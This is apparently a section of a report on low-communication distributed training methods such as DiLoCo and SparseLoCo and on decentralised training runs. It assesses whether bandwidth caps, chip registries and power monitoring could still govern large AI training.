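In ordinary data parallelism, the copies of a model average their gradients after every step. Low-communication training lets them drift apart for a while first. The idea comes from federated learning, in which phones and other devices train on their own data and a server averages their updates, as *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers adapted it to large language models in a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It repeats four steps:

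1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own share of the text.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called the outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients, use the result to update the shared model, and start again from there.

If θ is the shared model and θₘ is group m's copy after its H steps, the average difference over M groups is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ). Setting the new model to θ − Δ would average the copies. DiLoCo also applies momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper by a Google team, reports that momentum greatly improved the models in the original experiments. The groups exchange data once every H steps instead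 of after every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

The original method still sends all this data in one burst while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2025, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The chips keep training while they send each fragment. When they also send the data as four-bit numbers, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

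SparseLoCo, another successor, sends only the largest changes. It typically divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position. A block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update.

Two methods from 2026 relax the timing of these exchanges. In Decoupled DiLoCo, groups no longer wait for one another, and a central program merges updates from whichever groups are ready. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly different after an exchange, so part of the communication can overlap with training.

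Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly for reliability, because some chip in a very large cluster is nearly always broken. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. Large companies therefore have reason to improve these methods even if nobody builds a fixed set.

### The 70-billion-parameter example again

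In the earlier example, forty sets of 256 chips spent 280 seconds exchanging gradients for every second of calculation. If they exchange once every 500 steps, the exchange adds an average of 0.56 seconds to each one-second step. Four-bit updates cut that to 0.14 seconds.

| Method, with a 1 GB/s cap | Data each set sends per exchange | Delay per step | Speed compared with one set |
|---|---|---|---|
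| Exchange every step, 16-bit | 280 GB | 280 seconds | 0.14 times |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit | 280 GB | 0.56 seconds | 26 times |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit | 70 GB | 0.14 seconds | 35 times |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit, overlapped | 70 GB | none, in principle | 40 times |

In the last row, each set has 500 seconds to send 70 GB, so it needs 0.14 GB a second, slightly more than a one-gigabit home connection provides. A cap of 1 GB a second would no longer slow the cluster.

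### What the savings cost in model quality

The table shows how fast the sets process text, but the model learns less from each token when its copies train separately. The copies change in different directions, so the average of their changes is a less accurate correction than one calculated by all the sets together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* reports that performance gets worse as the number of steps between exchanges rises. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training separately wastes about 2% to 10% of the computation in the runs it models.

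Training usually becomes less efficient as more groups are added. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so matching ordinary training would take 1.5 times as much computation. Extending this naively to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. The same curve gives a factor of about two for forty sets, so the cluster in the example would make progress about 20 times as fast as one set, instead of 40 times.

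This is only a rough guide. The penalty seems to shrink as models get larger, which would help a 70-billion-parameter run, but Rahman notes that the experiments behind such estimates used at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is more favourable and reports test results comparable to those of ordinary training, but a moderate loss of efficiency might not show up in such tests.

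### Runs over the internet

An early example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s. Each server trained on its own for 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then the servers spent about eight minutes exchanging eight-bit updates. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train, so the method seems to have wasted little computation.

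*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a scoring system on a blockchain rewarded useful updates. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, most of them with eight B200s, which are Blackwell data-centre chips like the B300. They used SparseLoCo, training for 20 minutes and then exchanging updates for 70 seconds, so their chips were calculating 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

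The link speeds in the paper are hard to reconcile with these times. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads per participant. Each compressed update was about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. The figures would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. A server could then download about 0.5 GB a second, half the Commerce Department's example cap. Each server was in effect an eight-chip fixed set, and the cap would not have interfered with the run.

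The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with 84.3% against 80.6%. Because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data, the comparison is better evidence that the method works at this size than of how much the method lowers scores.

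INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B relied on data-centre chips, but the company Pluralis reports training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. Its system uses pipeline parallelism, because a single card has too little memory for the whole model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, which the company describes as a systems test.

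Training runs spread over slow connections are much less efficient than runs in one place. In an 8-billion-parameter run, Pluralis measured an average of 20.5% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% in a reference run on eight H100s in one place. The company supplied 92% of the computing power itself, and contributors supplied the other 8%, equivalent to about 14 RTX 4090s.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run over the internet with a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages, with one A100 per stage. The run reached about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. But the A100s used have 80 GB of memory each, two and a half times as much as an RTX 5090.

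The table compares three training runs over the internet with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained in one data centre. The figures for Covenant-72B and DeepSeek-V3 come from Rahman, and the Pluralis-13B figure is calculated by assuming six operations per parameter per token. Rahman's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is slightly lower than the earlier estimate of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which was based on the DeepSeek engineers' count of operations per token.

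| Run | Parameters | Total operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 160 B200s |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | home GPUs and cloud machines |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s |

All three internet runs were far smaller than those used to train frontier models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, a leading model that year. Covenant-72B was within Epoch AI's range for those runs, so it did not close the gap. The largest clusters have also grown. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 550,000 Blackwell data-centre chips, more than 3,000 times as many as contributed to a round of Covenant-72B.

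Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought this unlikely by 2030, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10²⁷.

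The small size of volunteer training runs is less reassuring than it looks, because a fixed set is mainly meant to stop well-funded buyers. A company or government that buys its own chips does not need volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own sites from communities that pool their computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a single 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites.

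### Whether a fixed set would still be useful

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that methods for training over slow connections undermine the main reason for restricting links. It says fixed sets may have modest benefits in the near term but calls their long-term value "increasingly questionable". Even if every set stayed within its limit, an inspector might not recognise several small jobs as parts of one large run. The paper therefore recommends fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation.

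Rahman is more optimistic about RAND's Fixed Set and says it would directly block the exchange DiLoCo needs. Whether it would depends entirely on the cap. A cap of 1 GB a second would allow speeds 80 times as fast as the home connections in Rahman's own model, which run at 100 megabits a second.

A regulator could tighten the cap. With four-bit, overlapped updates, forty sets would train no faster than one if each exchange took 20,000 seconds. To slow exchanges that much, the cap would have to be about 3.5 MB a second for each set of 256 chips, nearly 300 times tighter than the Commerce Department's example. Averaging forty copies also causes some loss, so a cap of 7 MB a second might be enough.

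A data centre might tolerate the cap if it applied only to output, although moving a finished 70-billion-parameter model out of the set would take about 11 hours. On gaming cards, however, even a cap of 1 GB a second would interfere with some laptops and video editing.

Developers would probably respond with stronger compression. SparseLoCo would reduce each set's update to about 1.9 GB, so even with an exchange every 30 steps, as in Covenant-72B, the cap would have to fall to about 1.6 MB a second. Very slow links still make training more expensive. In Rahman's model, which uses much smaller groups of chips, cutting the connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 makes the hardware for the same amount of training about 90 times as expensive.

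Rahman rejects caps on internet connections as a countermeasure, because a developer with expensive chips can easily pay for a fast line and nobody could audit every broadband customer. A cap inside the chip would avoid both problems, but it would apply only to new chips.

Making training more expensive might be enough to deter people from clustering gaming cards. Rahman estimates that spreading a run over 100-megabit connections roughly triples its cost. A company that is free to build an ordinary cluster would have no reason to pay that, because the added cost would outweigh gaming cards' remaining price advantage. But a buyer who can't get B300s legally, especially a government, may pay three times as much.

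**Small memory makes single cards harder to use.** Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) that most decentralised methods require each machine to train the entire model. With the common training method, 32 GB of memory is enough for only two billion parameters. Good software can raise this limit. In *LLMQ* (2026), Schultheis and Alistarh trained or adapted a 7-billion-parameter model on a single 16 GB gaming card and a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, partly by moving data out of the cards' memory.

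A larger model has to be split between cards. In the earlier 40-card example, each card in the middle of the line had to send about 0.2 GB a second. Epoch AI describes a Pluralis technique that compresses the data sent between cards by up to 100 times. If it achieved 100-fold compression here, the traffic would fall to about 2 MB (16 megabits) a second, well below the 60 megabits a second that Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed.

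Slow links are also less of a problem for larger models when engineers split them this way. Doubling the width of each layer doubles the data it passes on but quadruples the calculation it needs, so the cards have more time to send each result. Limited memory therefore makes training on gaming cards slower and more complicated, but does not rule it out.

Large training runs would still leave traces. Ten thousand RTX 5090s draw up to 5.75 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide from the electricity company if they were all in one building. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often detection based on power use would raise false alarms. Software that classifies jobs by their use of power, networks and chips has identified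 AI training with 95% accuracy when cloud companies cooperated, but it is less accurate when someone splits the training between several companies.

Rahman puts more weight on detecting a run through its hardware purchases and staff. A dispersed run needs more chips than a central one, and more staff to install and repair them, any of whom might report it. Rahman recommends a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice, and estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations on small, unregistered clusters would need $3.8 billion of hardware, which a private company would struggle to buy unnoticed.

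A registry of data-centre chips would miss gaming cards unless shops also had to report selling them. Rahman's proposed memory limit for unregistered clusters has a similar gap, because it counts only the high-bandwidth memory found in data-centre chips. A separate limit on computing speed could still cover a large group of gaming cards, if inspectors knew where it was.

### Reinforcement learning and finished models

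The calculations so far concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that worked. Generating the attempts often takes more than 90% of this second stage's time, according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*.

The machines that generate attempts don't need to communicate with one another. Each one needs a copy of the model and sends back its answers. The copy can be slightly out of date, often by two to five updates, so a new one can arrive while the machine keeps working. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines. The machines generating attempts did about four times as much computation as those updating the model.

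A fixed set would hardly slow this. A new copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB and would take 140 seconds to arrive through a 1 GB/s input cap. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB, so even the tighter output cap of 3.5 MB/s would let out almost 90 answers every second. The output cap would be a bigger problem for the set that updates the model, which would need 11 hours to send out each full copy, though its operators could send compressed changes instead.

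A fixed-set limit does not interfere with running a finished model that fits on one card, as in the earlier example of the rented RTX 4090s. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) reports that compressed versions of 27-billion-parameter Qwen models run on computers with 32 GB of memory or less.

A cap matters more for models too large for one card. BigScience's *Petals* already runs such models over the internet by giving each volunteer's GPU some of the layers. It generates up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and four for one with 180 billion. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for long tasks, since every token has to pass through all the machines in turn.

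A fixed set therefore mainly affects pretraining, and some developers can skip that stage by starting from a published model. Prime Intellect, for example, built INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, whose parameters were already public. These developers can improve the model with reinforcement learning and then run thousands of copies, with little need for fast links between sets.
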